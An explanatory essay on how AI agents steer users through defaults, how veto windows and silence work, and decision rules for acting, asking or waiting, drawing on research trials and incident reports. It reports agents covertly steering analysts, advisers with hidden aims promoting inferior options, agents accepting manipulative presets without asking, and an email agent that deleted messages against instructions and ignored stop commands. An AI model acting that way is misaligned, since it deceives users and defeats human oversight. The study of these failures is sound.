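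Suppose an analyst asks an agent whether a farm program raised productivity. The agent replies that crop yield per hectare is the natural measure, gives two good reasons, and writes the code. The analyst could change the measure by typing one sentence, but if they read the reply and move on, yield per hectare ends up in the report, just as a pre-ticked box on a form stays ticked. It may be hard to say who set this default. The preference could come from a deployer's instructions or from the model's training, and if it came from training, the developer may never have thought about farm yields.

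### A preference set by coin flip

When a user and an agent agree, it's usually impossible to tell whether the user followed the agent or would have made the same choice alone. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin solved this problem by choosing the agent's preferences at random. They recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the part of statistics that tries to separate effects from coincidences, and had them work with Claude Code for about an hour.

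In *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026), the participants analyzed data from a fictional farming cooperative that subsidized an optional advisory service for its members. The board wanted a productivity gain of about 3–4%. The participants had to estimate the service's effect on productivity and recommend either extending it to all farms or ending it. Their analysis involved four decisions, each with two defensible options.

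| Decision | Options | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | Whether success means more from the land or more for the money |
| Comparison method | Difference-in-differences, or levels adjustment | Whether to compare how farms changed over time, or their results after adjusting for other differences |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms, or the full membership | Whether the estimate describes those who joined or everyone |
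| Weighting | Per farm, or by production | Whether large farms count for more |
| Recommendation | Roll out, or discontinue | What the cooperative does next |

For each participant and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favor. The agent had hidden instructions to make an honest case for that option, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. No participant suspected that anyone had assigned the agent a side.

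On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the option the agent favored 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Some of them would have chosen it anyway. Suppose that a share m of decisions go whichever way the agent leans, and that the rest would come out the same regardless. Half of the rest will match the coin flip by luck, so

m + (1 − m)/2 = 0.86

which gives m = 0.72. Herdağdelen and colleagues report the same figure as their main effect: an option was 72 percentage points more popular when the agent favored it (p < .001). If nobody reacted against the agent's advice, the coin flip settled about seven in ten of these decisions.

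More research experience, more education or less trust in AI didn't reliably protect participants, according to *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. But the range of experience was limited. *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), an article on the German AI site KIberblick, reports that nearly a third of the participants had worked in analysis for two years or less, and that they knew the methods but were new to farming. Someone who had studied farm productivity for a decade might well have arrived with a firm view about yield per hectare.

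The researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started. Researchers register plans in advance so that they can't pick the analysis that gives the most striking result, and registering late offers less protection. The late registration hardly matters for the 72-point effect, which is too large to come from a favorable choice of analysis, but it matters more for the trial's two results of borderline statistical significance.

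### The final recommendation

The agent had much less direct influence on the recommendation. Participants were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend a policy when the agent favored it (p = 0.069). If the agent's preference had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur about 7% of the time, so the result misses the conventional 5% threshold. The estimate is imprecise because each participant made only one recommendation, compared with four analytical decisions, and the data fit an effect of 35 points about as well as no effect.

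The agent's lean also made participants 23 points more likely to recommend a policy that their own estimate didn't support, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.110).

A weaker effect at this stage makes sense because the participant had an estimate to compare with the board's threshold. An agent would have had difficulty arguing for a rollout when the estimated gain was 1%. The earlier decisions had no such check, and they helped determine the estimate. Herdağdelen and colleagues correctly predicted 82% of participants' recommendations using only the sides the agent had taken on the four analytical decisions. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

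That analysis was exploratory, and with 50 participants, the difference between 82% and 61% is only about ten people. Still, the result suggests how an agent could steer a conclusion without arguing for it. A manager who reviewed only the last step would see an analyst drawing a reasonable conclusion from a sound estimate.

### Persuaded or passive

Participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer, which will matter for deciding how much to blame the participants. Those who had always followed the agent were as confident in their recommendations as everyone else.

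Participants may have been persuaded or may have just let the agent's choice stand, but passivity can't explain the whole result. In 39% of decisions, they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, which is close to what a passive user does. Even if they followed the agent in all of those decisions, they must have followed it in at least (86 − 39)/61, or about 77%, of the decisions where they did take a position or ask.

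Participants who had already taken a side also switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. They seem to have been persuaded by the agent's argument, though some may have switched to avoid a dispute with software that was doing the work well.

The repeated arguments are weaker evidence of persuasion than they seem. An analyst who had gone along without thinking and later had to write down a reason would also repeat them, because the agent had given reasons for only one side. In 77% of decisions, the agent stated its preference before the participant took a position. In the light-bulb experiments, the installed bulb's advantage nearly disappeared when people had to think about the alternative first, but here the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option.

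A follow-up could separate the two explanations by giving some participants an agent that picks an option without comment and others an agent that argues for its pick. If both groups followed the agent equally often, the arguments would have little effect. The researchers could also present the case for the other side a week later and count how many participants change their minds, much as Allcott and colleagues asked people to choose again after two weeks of using Bing.

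Following the agent may also have been sensible. IT之家 reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. An analyst who sees that the agent writes better code has some reason to take its advice. But the agent's coding skill is weak evidence that it knows whether a cooperative should give its large farms more weight than its small ones. That depends on what the members want, and the analyst might have asked them.

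In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), 20 professionals thought aloud while using an agent on a data-science hiring test from a large American company. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions, and experts more often slowed down to check the agent's work. These findings are compatible with the trial, despite the apparent contradiction, because the hiring test had wrong answers for an expert to find. Both options in the trial were defensible, so a careful check for errors would have found nothing to correct.

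People may be no better at noticing when the favored option is worse. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people rated their options in everyday decisions before and after consulting an AI adviser. Some advisers had a hidden aim of promoting an inferior option, such as a fitness tracker that locks its owner into a subscription. These advisers shifted preferences toward the inferior option by up to 38 points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. In the emotional decisions, 86.5% of participants called the adviser with only a hidden aim helpful, compared with 87.2% for the neutral adviser, so a company that relied on satisfaction ratings would have missed the problem.

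Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents should give the best argument for every option, or ask for the user's view before offering their own. The second proposal brings the decision closer to active choice. Both would take time, and a user who had to consider two sides of every small decision would probably soon stop reading, as people do with permission prompts. An agent could run the analysis both ways and use these methods only for decisions that might change the conclusion.

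### One preference across a thousand analyses

If 1,000 analysts choose independently between options A and B, and each is equally likely to pick either, about 500 will pick A, and the number will seldom fall outside 470 to 530. If they all use an agent that favors A, and 86% accept its choice, 860 will pick A, and if A is wrong, all 860 analyses will contain the same error.

This can happen even if the agent's judgment is no worse than the analysts'. Suppose A and B are equally likely to be wrong. With independent analysts, about 500 make the mistake. With the shared agent, either 860 or 140 do, which also averages 500. The agent makes the mistakes happen together without raising their expected number.

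That weakens agreement as evidence. Suppose that each of the 1,000 analysts, working alone, has a 55% chance of being right. Individual errors largely cancel out, and the majority will be right more than 99% of the time. If 86% of them instead follow an agent that is right 55% of the time, the majority matches the agent's conclusion and is also right only 55% of the time. A reader could easily mistake 860 matching reports for overwhelming support. According to IT之家, Herdağdelen and colleagues warn of this kind of false consensus, including in research on AI safety.

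The effect builds up over several decisions. If analysts follow the agent 86% of the time on each of four independent decisions, about 547 out of 1,000 will make all four choices it favored. If they were equally likely to choose either option each time, about 63 would.

In the trial, the coin flips pushed different participants in different directions, a protection ordinary users don't have. KIberblick reports that when the researchers ran the agent without assigning it a side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. So another user, or a reviewer who asked the same agent for a second opinion, would usually get the same answer.

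Human analysts aren't fully independent either, since they read the same textbooks and copy each other's methods, so an even split is an idealized comparison. They also bring their own politics to the work. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) gave two coding agents a well-known dataset on whether immigration reduces support for social policy. Prior beliefs about the answer had been a major reason human research teams reached different estimates. When the prompt stated an anti-immigration belief, both agents' average estimates moved only from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations, which is no detectable change. Agents that ignore a user's politics may well produce less biased work, but they also remove one source of variety between analyses.

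An agent's conclusions can change with how the evidence is framed. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) describes agents that analyzed the same medical evidence in two frames, one matching what the models would already expect and one contradicting it. The rates at which they reached the expected conclusion differed by 88 percentage points. The gap fell to 72 points when the prompt specified which effect to estimate, and to 54 when it also explained that follow-up visits and medication came after the exposure. Users can therefore reduce an agent's influence by specifying the analysis, but they have to know which details matter, and much of the influence remained.

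The complex-systems researcher Jana Lasser thinks a shared lean could change how large organizations are run. But Lasser (2026) also notes in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?* that the farm task was fairly low-stakes and value-neutral, and suggests that people may resist more when a decision matters to them or the lean conflicts with their own. This is plausible, and the trial can't rule it out. Many of the decisions people hand to agents are low-stakes, though, and a small push repeated across thousands of them can add up.

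### When the agent meets someone else's default

An agent also encounters defaults that other people have set. Suppose the subscription assistant logs in to the seller's site to cancel, and the page has "pause for three months" selected instead. The user will never see the page. If the agent leaves the selection alone, the seller's default takes effect without either of them choosing it, and the charges resume in three months.

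In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) tested eight language models on a game that psychologists had designed for people. A player chooses one of several baskets, each holding hidden quantities of prizes that differ in value. A basket's score is the sum of each prize's quantity times its value, and the player loses 2 points for each quantity they reveal. In half the games, the player can first accept a default, the basket with the most prizes in total.

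That default is usually good but sometimes poor. Suppose prize A is worth 25 points and prize B is worth 5. A basket with two As and nine Bs has 11 prizes and is worth 95 points. A basket with seven As and two Bs has only nine prizes but is worth 185. The default would be the first basket, because it has more prizes.

These are the average scores for people and six of the models. Choosing at random would earn 150 points, and playing perfectly would earn about 184.

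| Player | Points without a default | Points with a default |
|---|---|---|
| People | 160.9 | 174.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 146.5 | 179.0 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 143.0 | 179.5 |
| GPT-4o | 162.7 | 179.5 |
| o3-Mini | 158.9 | 179.5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148.3 | 179.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 151.1 | 177.1 |

Four models that played quite differently without the default earned exactly the same amount with it, most likely because they accepted it every time. GPT-4o Mini did worse than random play without the default because it paid to reveal far too much. It gained over 36 points with the default, while people gained 14.

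Cherep and colleagues call the models hypersensitive because defaults influenced them even more than they influence people. Asking the models to reason step by step, or showing them examples of human play, didn't solve this. But accepting the default was a good policy in this game, and the models scored at least as well as people by doing it. The result is worrying for settings where whoever sets the default profits from a bad choice, because an agent that accepts every default will do badly there.

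In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, along with a smaller model from each company. They had 3,600 agents shop in a simulated online grocery store and pick one product from each of six categories, making 21,600 decisions in total. Some agents saw an ordinary shop, some a preset option, and some a social cue, which appeals to what other people do. Half the configurations used no step-by-step reasoning and half used a lot.

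Both the preset options and the social cues changed what agents bought. More reasoning made agents less susceptible to presets, mostly in the larger models, but more susceptible to social cues, mostly in the smaller ones. A user who increases reasoning on a small model could therefore get most of the added susceptibility to social cues and little of the protection against presets.

Halimeh and colleagues compare this to fast and slow thinking in people, without claiming that the models have either. A simpler reading is that a preset box gives an agent that works through the options little reason to favor it, while the agent can count a product's popularity as evidence. Popularity is sometimes good evidence, but a shop can write "most customers choose this" beside any product.

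Reasoning also doesn't help if the agent notices a bad default and accepts it anyway. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested six agents on 16 kinds of manipulative web design, including a harmful preselected setting. They recorded the agents' stated reasons for their actions and found that agents sometimes missed a trick and sometimes recognized it but went ahead. Agents often put finishing the task first, although the instructions allowed them to stop. In one case, an agent subscribing to a content creator also agreed to personalized advertising without checking with the user, because the page made this look necessary.

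When people supervised the agent, which passive users don't do, the pair avoided more of the tricks. But supervisors also narrowed their attention and found the work tiring, and some of the tricks still worked.

A seller who shows a preselected box to 1,000 human shoppers can expect some of them to untick it. If all 1,000 use the same agent, the box may stay ticked for nearly all of them or nearly none, because the agent tends to respond the same way each time. The seller can also try different designs on that agent until one works. The developer can correct the agent for all 1,000 shoppers at once, but only after somebody notices what it has been accepting.

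## Time limits for objecting, and what silence tells an agent

An agent that accepts a seller's pre-ticked box without telling its user gives the user no chance to object. A veto window gives the user time to object before the agent acts, but six things must go right for a user to stop an action they dislike. If one of them goes wrong, the agent often gets no reply, just as it would if the user were happy with the plan.

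### From announcement to stop

In the subscription example, each step could fail in an ordinary way.

| Step | What has to happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Announce | The agent tells the user what it will do and when | The message lands in a spam folder |
| Notice | The user sees the message in time | The user is on a flight |
| Understand | The user grasps what will happen | "Tidying your recurring payments" doesn't mention closing an account |
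| Decide | The user concludes that they don't want it | They assume the agent knows something they don't |
| Object | The user finds the control and uses it | They are locked out of the app |
| Stop | The system halts before the action takes effect | The agent has already sent the cancellation |

The chances of success at each step multiply. In a made-up example where each of six steps works 90% of the time once the earlier ones have worked, only 0.9⁶, or 53%, of the users who dislike the action can stop it. One weak step also limits the total, so if half of these users don't see the message in time, improving the stop button can't raise that share above 50%.

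*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) describes the 1994 crash of an Airbus at Nagoya, Japan, which killed 264 people. While both pilots were trying to land, the copilot accidentally switched on a mode that makes the plane climb away from the runway. The pilots noticed the trouble and pushed against it, but they couldn't work out that the autopilot was causing it, and its design didn't let them override it with the control stick. Olson also cites a simulator study in which nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the screen with the information they needed still missed the error because the screen was so cluttered.

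### How much silence adds

Let p be the share of users who want an action, and v the share of the others who manage to stop it. Assume that nobody stops an action they want. The silent users are then everyone who wants the action, p, plus those who don't want it but failed to stop it, (1 − p)(1 − v). The chance that a silent user wants the action is

p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − v))

Suppose 900 of 1,000 users want the action and v is 0.3. Of the 100 who don't want it, 30 stop it and 70 stay silent. That leaves 970 silent users, of whom 900, or 92.8%, want the action. The agent could have assumed 90% before it announced anything, so the veto window raised its estimate by less than three percentage points.

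Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. With v = 0.136 and p = 0.99, silence raises the estimate from 99% to about 99.1%. The actual increase may be even smaller, because the testers had to click something to continue, while a user can let a veto window pass without looking at it.

Silence is strong evidence only when nearly everyone who dislikes an action manages to stop it. To raise the estimate from 90% to 99%, v would have to be about 91%. The formula also leaves out mistaken objections. If 30% of users stop the action whether they want it or not, perhaps because they tap the nearest button to clear the message, the agent learns nothing from silence and the estimate stays at 90%.

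An agent that treats each silence as new evidence of approval could become very confident about a user who has muted its notifications. Suppose the agent puts the chance that a user approves of a type of action at 90%, and the user then lets ten such actions go ahead. If a user who disapproved would have had an independent 30% chance of stopping each one, the estimate rises to 99.7%. But if 30% of users read every message and the other 70% read none, the estimate rises only to 92.8%, the same as after one silence.

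Developers can estimate v by asking a sample of silent users afterwards whether they had wanted the action, or by announcing a harmless test action that almost nobody would want and counting the objections. Without such an estimate, a high rate of silence is weak evidence that users are satisfied.

### Management by consent and by exception

Researchers who study supervised automation call it management by consent when a system asks before acting (level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale), and management by exception when it acts unless stopped (level 6). Under management by consent, a supervisor's absence causes delay but no unwanted action. A supervisor who is present can still approve something they haven't understood.

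In *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001), 30 Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight descents while responding to air traffic control instructions. Every descent contained a conflict, either because the instruction had incompatible goals or because the automation carried it out incorrectly. The pilots often missed the conflict and let the automation proceed, especially when they were short of time. They were most likely to miss it when the automation did more than they expected.

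According to Olson, pilots mostly check whether the automation has done what they expected, so they don't look for other changes. For example, some flight computers delete all the altitude restrictions when a pilot changes the landing runway. In the same way, someone who approves "cancel this subscription" may check that the agent has picked the right subscription without wondering whether the seller will also delete the photographs.

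Few studies directly compare management by consent with management by exception, and their results don't agree. *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, by Cummings and Mitchell, discusses two earlier experiments in which people supervised up to four drones. In one, operators did best under management by consent, and in the other, the level of automation made no difference.

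Cummings and Mitchell then ran their own experiment with 12 participants, who each supervised four simulated drones on a bombing mission. Three people worked at each of four levels of automation. At the highest level, the software armed and fired by itself, but a box appeared up to 30 seconds before each step so the operator could veto it. Commanders sometimes removed a target from the list by chat message, and the operator had to recognize that the message applied to a strike that was about to happen.

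*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) says in its summary that management by exception produced the best performance on several measures but also more mistaken strikes. The evidence for more mistaken strikes is thin, because the difference between levels of automation was not statistically significant and the operators who did everything by hand also hit more wrong targets than the two groups with intermediate levels of automation. None of the four levels was strictly management by consent. Workload had a clearer effect. Across all groups, operators destroyed seven wrong targets when plans changed often and one when plans changed less often.

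Mitchell and colleagues give a real example of the same danger. The U.S. Army often ran its Patriot air-defense system at level 6, and they consider it particularly prone to mistaken firing. During the Iraq war in 2003 (they give the year as 2004), Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. The deaths show how much can depend on a few seconds of human attention, but the Army's frequent use of level 6 doesn't establish what happened in these two cases. The remedy would depend on whether the crew let a veto window lapse or approved the shot itself.

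Even with a longer window, the supervisor still has to choose when to step in. *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (Dekker and Woods, 1999) reports a study of a proposed system in which aircraft would choose their own routes and air traffic controllers would handle only the exceptions. Four controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher worked through an incident in which one plane lost its radio and stopped reporting its altitude. They considered taking control of all the incoming traffic, which would have overloaded them, and then of only the closest planes, which might have pushed those into the path of others. They did not agree on what to do, and one finally asked whether they had to do anything.

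Dekker and Woods call this a double bind. A supervisor has too little evidence to justify interfering early on, and may have no useful way to interfere once the evidence is good. The exercise was small and had no hard time limit, so real controllers might do worse. The same problem could affect the user of an agent that announces a week of linked actions on Monday. The plan looks fine that day, but by Thursday, stopping it would leave the user with a booked hotel and no flight. Dekker and Woods recommend that the machine keep people informed as a task becomes harder, instead of sounding an alarm when it can no longer handle it.

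### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple model to explain why a machine should give a human the chance to stop it. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to either switch it off or let it go ahead. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but is uncertain what that is. A rational human who knows their own preferences will switch the robot off exactly when the action would do harm.

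Suppose cancelling a subscription has an 80% chance of being worth $100 to the user and a 20% chance of costing them $200. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × $100 − 0.2 × $200 = $40 on average, and switching off is worth nothing. Waiting for the user's response is worth 0.8 × $100 = $80 on average, because the user blocks the harmful cancellations and allows the rest. The extra $40 is the value of the information in the user's response.

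That value disappears if the response doesn't depend on whether the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a response to lightning striking the switch, and show that waiting for it can never beat the better of acting and switching off. An inattentive user's silence is such a response. If silence lets the action proceed, the veto window only delays it, and waiting is worth $40, the same as acting at once. If silence blocks the action, the permission prompt amounts to a refusal, and waiting is worth nothing, the same as switching off.

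Most groups of users include both kinds of people. If 30% attend and the rest never respond, a veto window is worth 0.3 × $80 + 0.7 × $40 = $52 per user, and asking first is worth 0.3 × $80 = $24. If a wrong cancellation costs $600 instead of $200, asking first is still worth $24, but the veto window loses $4 per user because the silent 70% lose an average of $40 each.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive a general result for a robot whose uncertainty follows a bell curve:

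Δ = σ²R − |μ|C

Here Δ is how much better waiting is than the best alternative, μ is the robot's average estimate of the action's value, and σ² is the variance of that estimate. R measures how strongly the human's chance of allowing the action rises with its value, and C is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. If the human is inattentive, R is zero, so waiting can't be better than the best alternative, however uncertain the robot is. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any pattern of human error and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

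Even an attentive, rational human may know too little to give a useful answer. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent that has obtained code to delete a user's files. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the user knows which. The code works on only one version, and only the agent knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs.

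| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the agent always asks "shall I run it?" and adds nothing else, the user does best to say yes on version 2.0 and no on version 1.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75 if the agent runs version 1.0 code without asking, since the worst outcome is mild, and asks only about version 2.0 code. Under these rules, the best policy sometimes has the agent act without asking, even when the human is perfectly rational.

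The result changes if the agent says which version the code is for. The user then approves exactly the two matching cases, and the average rises to (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an agent that can pass on everything it has observed loses nothing by leaving the decision to the human. They also find that in some cases, letting the agent say a little more, but not everything, makes it best for the agent to defer less. Their model assumes that answering takes no effort and that the user takes everything in, which is optimistic for someone reading a notification on a bus. Still, the user can make a far better decision about whether to veto if the agent says "I'll cancel this tonight, and the seller will delete your photos" rather than just "I'll cancel this tonight".

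### A stop command that didn't work

A time limit for objecting doesn't help if the system carries on after the user objects. On February 23, 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, posted on X about an accident with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. She had asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five*, 2026), but it started deleting them anyway.

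Yue's screenshots show her ordering the agent to stop, according to Krebs on Security (2026). "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in a post quoted in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026). She had to run to the computer where the agent was working to end the program. By then, the agent had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails, according to Wang and colleagues.

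Yue had told the agent to ask first, so it should have left her inbox alone when she said nothing. The same setup had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. The real inbox was much larger, and the instruction seems to have been lost when the program condensed its working memory to make room, which can also happen in Claude Code. When Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered the rule, it replied that it did and had violated it. That reply is poor evidence of what went wrong, because her question had just reminded it of the rule.

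She noticed what the agent was doing, understood it and decided to object, but her objection failed. For the emails already gone, it had no more effect than silence. She also knew which program to end and could reach the computer, which many users of such agents couldn't have done.

This is one person's account of one accident, but Wang and colleagues found others. In 42 of their 695 incidents, an attempt to stop the system or hand control to a human failed. Another category covers 60 incidents in which people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it in time, and 54 of those involved agents working with high autonomy. One coding agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. The counts reflect what reporters chose to cover, so they don't measure how often vetoes fail in ordinary use.

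Wang and colleagues argue that a prohibition typed into a prompt is only a request, which the agent weighs against its other instructions. A dependable veto therefore needs a control that works even if the agent ignores the prohibition. For instance, the email service could refuse all deletions until the objection window closes, or a button on the user's phone could cut off the agent's access to the account. Developers should test that control under realistic conditions, with a full inbox, a busy agent and a user who has only a phone.

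### When time runs out

When a veto window ends with no reply, an agent can go ahead, drop the action or allow more time. The right choice depends largely on where the deadline came from. If the agent chose the deadline itself, such as six in the evening for cleaning an inbox, it can usually wait until the user is back. If a subscription renews tomorrow, waiting can also do harm, because the user may be charged for a renewal they didn't want.

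Silence seldom justifies an action that wasn't already justified. If the probability that the user wants the action (p) is 0.9, going ahead does more good than harm on average as long as the harm to a user who doesn't want it is less than nine times the benefit to one who does. If a user who doesn't want the action has a 0.3 probability of objecting during the veto window (v), silence raises that limit to about 13 times. An action whose potential harm is 50 times its benefit would still be unjustified after the user stayed silent.

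Cummings and Mitchell take a similar view of drones. They suggest that management by exception may not be feasible when a mistake is as serious as wrongly firing a weapon, even if it improves overall performance, but that more automation may suit reconnaissance. For agents, a sensible rule is that a proposal for an irreversible deletion, payment or publication should lapse if nobody replies. The agent can then ask again, preferably through another channel. If it knows that the message bounced or that the user is on a flight, it shouldn't start the countdown.

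For small actions that the user can reverse, the agent can go ahead, report what it did and leave time to undo it. This helps people who missed the announcement, but the agent has to choose a reversible method in advance. Wang and colleagues describe a Google coding agent that was asked to clear one project's temporary files and instead deleted everything on that section of the user's drive, with a command that bypasses the recycle bin. An email agent could clear an inbox just as well by moving messages to a trash folder for 30 days as by deleting them.

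The agent should also record the outcome as "no reply" rather than "approved". Otherwise ten unread messages could later look like ten decisions, and the agent might use them to justify skipping the eleventh announcement.

If the subscription assistant has heard nothing by evening, it should find out what the seller does with closed accounts. If the seller keeps them for a month, the assistant can cancel and tell the user how to restore the account. If the seller erases them at once, the assistant should let the subscription renew, because nobody could recover ten years of deleted photographs. The user may waste one more payment, but they can cancel next month.

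## When an agent should act, ask or wait

Cancelling only if the seller can restore the account applies an older rule for assistants that have to guess what people want. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research set out the rule in 1999 in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, using the example of LookOut, a program for Microsoft's Outlook email and calendar software. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated from the text how likely the user was to want to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

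Horvitz's rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value. Each option has one value if the user wants the action and another if they don't. If p is the probability that they want it, then

expected value = p × (value if they want it) + (1 − p) × (value if they don't)

Suppose the values are as follows, on a scale from 0 to 1. These numbers are made up.

| Option | User wants the action | User doesn't want it |
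|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Asking is a little worse than acting if the user wants the action, because they have to reply, but much better if they don't want it. With these values, the program should do nothing when p is below 14%, ask when it is between 14% and 71%, and act when it is above 71%.

Both thresholds depend on the circumstances. An unwanted pop-up does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the program should require more evidence before it acts. A user in a hurry loses more if the program fails to help, so the program can act on less evidence. LookOut let its users enter their own values or set the two thresholds directly.

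When a user didn't answer LookOut's question, it waited, for longer if it had estimated that the user probably wanted help, and then made an apologetic gesture and disappeared without acting. But Horvitz assigned the same value to asking any user who wants the action, whether or not they reply. That is reasonable when the user is at a computer reading email, but it works less well for an agent whose user may be on a plane.

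### Adding the people who don't reply

Let G be the gain from an action the user wants, L the loss from one they don't, and c the burden on each user, in time and annoyance, of being asked. When asked, a share r of users answer. If the agent announces the action and goes ahead unless stopped, a share v of the users who don't want it stop it.

| Option | Average value per user |
|---|---|
| Wait, leaving things as they are | 0 |
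| Ask first | rpG − c |
| Act unless stopped | pG − (1 − p)(1 − v)L |

This assumes that everyone who answers a question answers correctly, that nobody stops an action they want, and that the announcement itself has no drawbacks.

Suppose a million people use the subscription assistant and 90% of them want to cancel. If the assistant asks users whether to cancel, 60% reply. If it instead announces that it will cancel, 30% of those who want to keep the subscription stop the cancellation in time. Asking has no downside. All of these values are assumptions.

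| Setting | Cancellations users wanted and got | Cancellations users wanted but didn't get | Cancellations users didn't want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 900,000 | 0 |
| Ask first | 540,000 | 360,000 | 0 |
| Cancel unless stopped | 900,000 | 0 | 70,000 |

Cancelling unless the user objects helps 360,000 more people than asking first, but it harms 70,000. It is better overall only if an unwanted cancellation does less than about 5.1 times as much harm as a wanted one does good (360,000/70,000). If a wanted cancellation saves $10, the harm from an unwanted one must be less than about $51.

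If each unwanted cancellation causes a $30 loss, cancelling unless stopped is worth $6.9 million and asking is worth $5.4 million. If the loss is $100, cancelling is worth only $2 million, so the assistant should ask. Cancelling is still better than waiting at any loss below about $129, so an agent that considers only acting and waiting, and not asking, will act too often.

The limit of $51 depends heavily on the assumption that more people answer a question than stop an unwanted action. If r and v are equal, the limit is $90 whatever their value, because nine of the silent users want to cancel for every one who doesn't. Asking has an extra advantage in the example because 60% of people answer a question, while only 30% stop an unwanted action. A company should measure both shares by trying the two settings on random groups of users before it relies on a calculation like this.

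Careless answers weaken the case for asking. Suppose a third of the people who reply but want to keep their subscription approve the cancellation anyway. Asking then causes 20,000 unwanted cancellations, and the limit rises from $51 to $72. It rises because asking gives less protection, not because cancelling unless the user objects has become safer.

The cost of asking also matters, though less in this case. At 50 cents a question, the limit rises to about $59. Horvitz found that an assistant can annoy users less by timing its offers of help well. LookOut's users preferred it to wait a few seconds before offering help, and to wait longer, up to a point, when they had opened a longer message.

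### Undo, larger losses and poor estimates

Suppose the seller deletes closed accounts, and each unwanted deletion costs the user $200. The assistant should ask, because $200 is well above the limit. But if the seller keeps closed accounts for a month, a user who notices in time can restore theirs for about $10 of trouble. If 80% of affected users do so, the average loss is 0.8 × $10 + 0.2 × $200 = $48, and cancelling is slightly better than asking. If only 70% do, the average loss is $67, and the assistant should still ask.

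An undo button is little help to users who don't know they need it. People who missed the first message may well miss the second, but a month gives them more chances to find out. Many will find out when they next try to log in, so a 30-day undo period protects someone who uses the service every week much better than someone who opens a photo archive once a year.

When nobody can undo the action, asking is better if a mistake loses enough money. At $500 for each unwanted cancellation, cancelling unless the user stops it loses $26 million. It would beat asking only if at least about 93% of the people who wanted to keep their subscription managed to stop the cancellation.

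The agent can also take a smaller action. Horvitz recommended this when a program is unsure, and LookOut showed the user a whole week of the calendar when it couldn't identify the day. The subscription assistant could pause the subscription instead of cancelling it. Suppose that a pause saves $7 and a cancellation saves $10, but an unwanted pause costs only $10 and an unwanted cancellation costs $100. Pausing unless the user objects is then worth $5.60 per user, compared with $5.40 for asking and $2 for cancelling unless the user objects. Users also keep their photographs during a pause.

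The limit is also very sensitive to p, the share of users who want the action.

| Share who want the action | Acting beats asking if the loss is less than |
|---|---|
| 99% | 56.6 times the gain |
| 95% | 10.9 times the gain |
| 90% | 5.1 times the gain |
| 80% | 2.3 times the gain |
| 50% | 0.6 times the gain |

Suppose the assistant believes that 95% of users want to cancel, but the true share is 80%, and an unwanted cancellation costs $50. It expects $7.75 per user from cancelling and $5.70 from asking, so it cancels. At the true share, cancelling is worth $1 per user and asking is worth $4.80. An agent that infers approval from earlier silences is prone to this mistake, because silence usually gives it little new information.

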